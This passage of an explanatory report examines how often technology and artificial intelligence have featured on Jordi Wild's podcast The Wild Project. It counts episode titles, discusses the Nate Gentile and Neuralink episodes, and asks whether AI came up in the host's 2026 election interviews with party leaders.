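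Wild gave his own account a few days later, including how the candidates had behaved off camera. He admitted that Vox's cancellation had affected his interview with Feijóo, according to El Plural's *Intrahistoria de las entrevistas de Jordi Wild* (2026). This partly supports the complaint that the candidates did not face equal conditions, but it does not show that he was harder on Feijóo as a result.

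## How technology and artificial intelligence entered the show

Technology featured on The Wild Project long before the party leaders did. On 18 November 2021, Wild published #95, an episode of just over three hours with Nate Gentile, a computer engineer who runs one of YouTube's biggest technology channels.

### Specialists and news items

The Wild Project (2021) described the conversation as covering subjects that affect everybody. Gentile would explain what was happening with the world's microchips, why the PlayStation 5 was not on sale anywhere, why people should be careful with hackers, how a quantum computer works and which PC was the best value. He would also discuss Bill Gates's contentious early career, which appears in the title as "Bill Gates tramposo" (Bill Gates the cheat). These are mostly questions a customer would ask, and only the one about quantum computers clearly needed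 an engineer to answer it.

Episode #95 does not count as an AI episode because its description does not mention AI, although Wild and Gentile could easily have discussed it in three hours. The omission is not surprising, because OpenAI did not release its chatbot ChatGPT until a year later.

Technology also comes up as news in the show's tertulias. On 13 February 2024 the panel discussed Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, which had just put its first chip in a person. According to The Wild Project (2024), the same episode covered Nayib Bukele's re-election in El Salvador, an airline that weighed its passengers before boarding and Wild's fighting tournament. The episode lasted about three hours and 37 minutes, so if the panel got through a dozen stories, each had about 18 minutes, too little time to explain properly how a brain implant works.

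In January 2023, The Wild Project similarly listed the Doomsday Clock alongside stories about a woman who went to Turkey for breast surgery and came home without teeth, and a row over a new M&M's character. The clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself, had moved nearer to midnight than ever before, mainly because of the war in Ukraine.

Guests from other fields also brought up technology, usually as a problem in daily life. In October 2022, the journalist Juan Soto Ivars came on to explain, among other things, why social networks had become a place of terrible surveillance, as The Wild Project (2022) put it. A month earlier, The Wild Project (2022) had promised gaming YouTuber alexelcapo's opinion on loot boxes, which sell players random prizes inside a video game.

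### How often AI was the subject

In its standard description, The Wild Project lists current affairs, science, sport, philosophy, psychology and mystery, but not technology. The titles of 17 episodes from October 2021 to July 2024 fit that description. The table counts a title as AI if it names AI, and as other technology if it names computing, a device, or a technology company or its founder. It excludes video games, streamers and physics.

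| Year | Titles | AI | Other technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The two technology titles belong to Gentile's episode and the Neuralink tertulia. The rule excludes a 2023 conversation on The Wild Project that touched on whether we live in a simulation, because its main subjects were God and quantum physics. The other guests in the count include the footballer Ferran Torres, who was invited to talk about recovering from a low point (The Wild Project, 2023), and the magician El Mago Pop, who, according to The Wild Project (2024), had teleported four people in New York.

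Seventeen titles are a small share of the roughly 360 episodes the show had by February 2026, and only 12 of the 17 date from after the release of ChatGPT. If one title in ten had named AI after that release, a random sample of 12 would still contain no AI title 28% of the time. If one in five had named it, the chance would be about 7%. So AI was probably not a regular headline subject up to the summer of 2024, but it could have headlined an episode every couple of months. The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest because the sample is not random. Five of the 12 episodes came out within four weeks of each other.

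Titles also miss most of what a tertulia covers, and these stop just before the two years in which AI became a much bigger story. The description of the tertulia that opened the season in September 2025 gives a small hint about that period. It lists six subjects, including a campaign to exterminate Labubu dolls as satanic, an advertisement with the actress Sydney Sweeney and Donald Trump's request for money "to get to heaven". The subject closest to technology was the death of a streamer during a live broadcast, after abuse that thousands of viewers had paid to watch. AI was not listed, though the description ended with "and much more".

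An AI episode with a specialist would need a guest who does for AI what Gentile did for computers. Two obvious candidates are Carlos Santana, who explains AI on the YouTube channel DotCSV, and Jon Hernández, whose own AI channel has more than 800,000 subscribers. It is unclear whether either has been on Wild's show. In an interview on La Fórmula Podcast, Hernández warned about weak regulation, cybersecurity threats and the end of jobs built on repetitive tasks (Hadad, 2026, *Los riesgos de la IA y el futuro del empleo*). The interview appeared on 13 November 2026, the same day as Wild's election interviews, but because it was on a different show, it is not evidence of what Wild's audience has heard.

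### The election interviews and Wild's own opinion

Wild had a good opportunity to ask about AI when he interviewed Sánchez. On 21 September 2026, less than eight weeks before the interview came out, the prime minister had called for a "social contract" for AI and for strict regulation. He said that regulation could not be left to "tecnoligarcas" (technology oligarchs), according to Navarro (2026) in *Sánchez pide un contrato social para la IA y advierte*. Wild could have asked him what the contract would contain, and asked Feijóo and Colau whether they agreed.

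It is unclear whether Wild asked the candidates about AI. The headline of Muñoz (2026), *Economía, vivienda, crisis en Ceuta y migración*, lists the economy, housing, the crisis in Ceuta and migration as the subjects on which the candidates differed. Chimeno Subirats's list adds trains and corruption. AI is on neither list, so it was probably not a main subject, but in such a long conversation Wild could have asked about it without a headline mentioning it. Ibáñez's complaints about what Wild left out concern court cases, so they do little to settle the question.

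Wild's own opinion of AI is also unclear. He may well have given one somewhere in 360 episodes, which come to more than 1,200 hours at the show's average length. His choice of guests is not a reliable guide to his views, since nobody could have told from the guest list of his conspiracy debate which side he was on.
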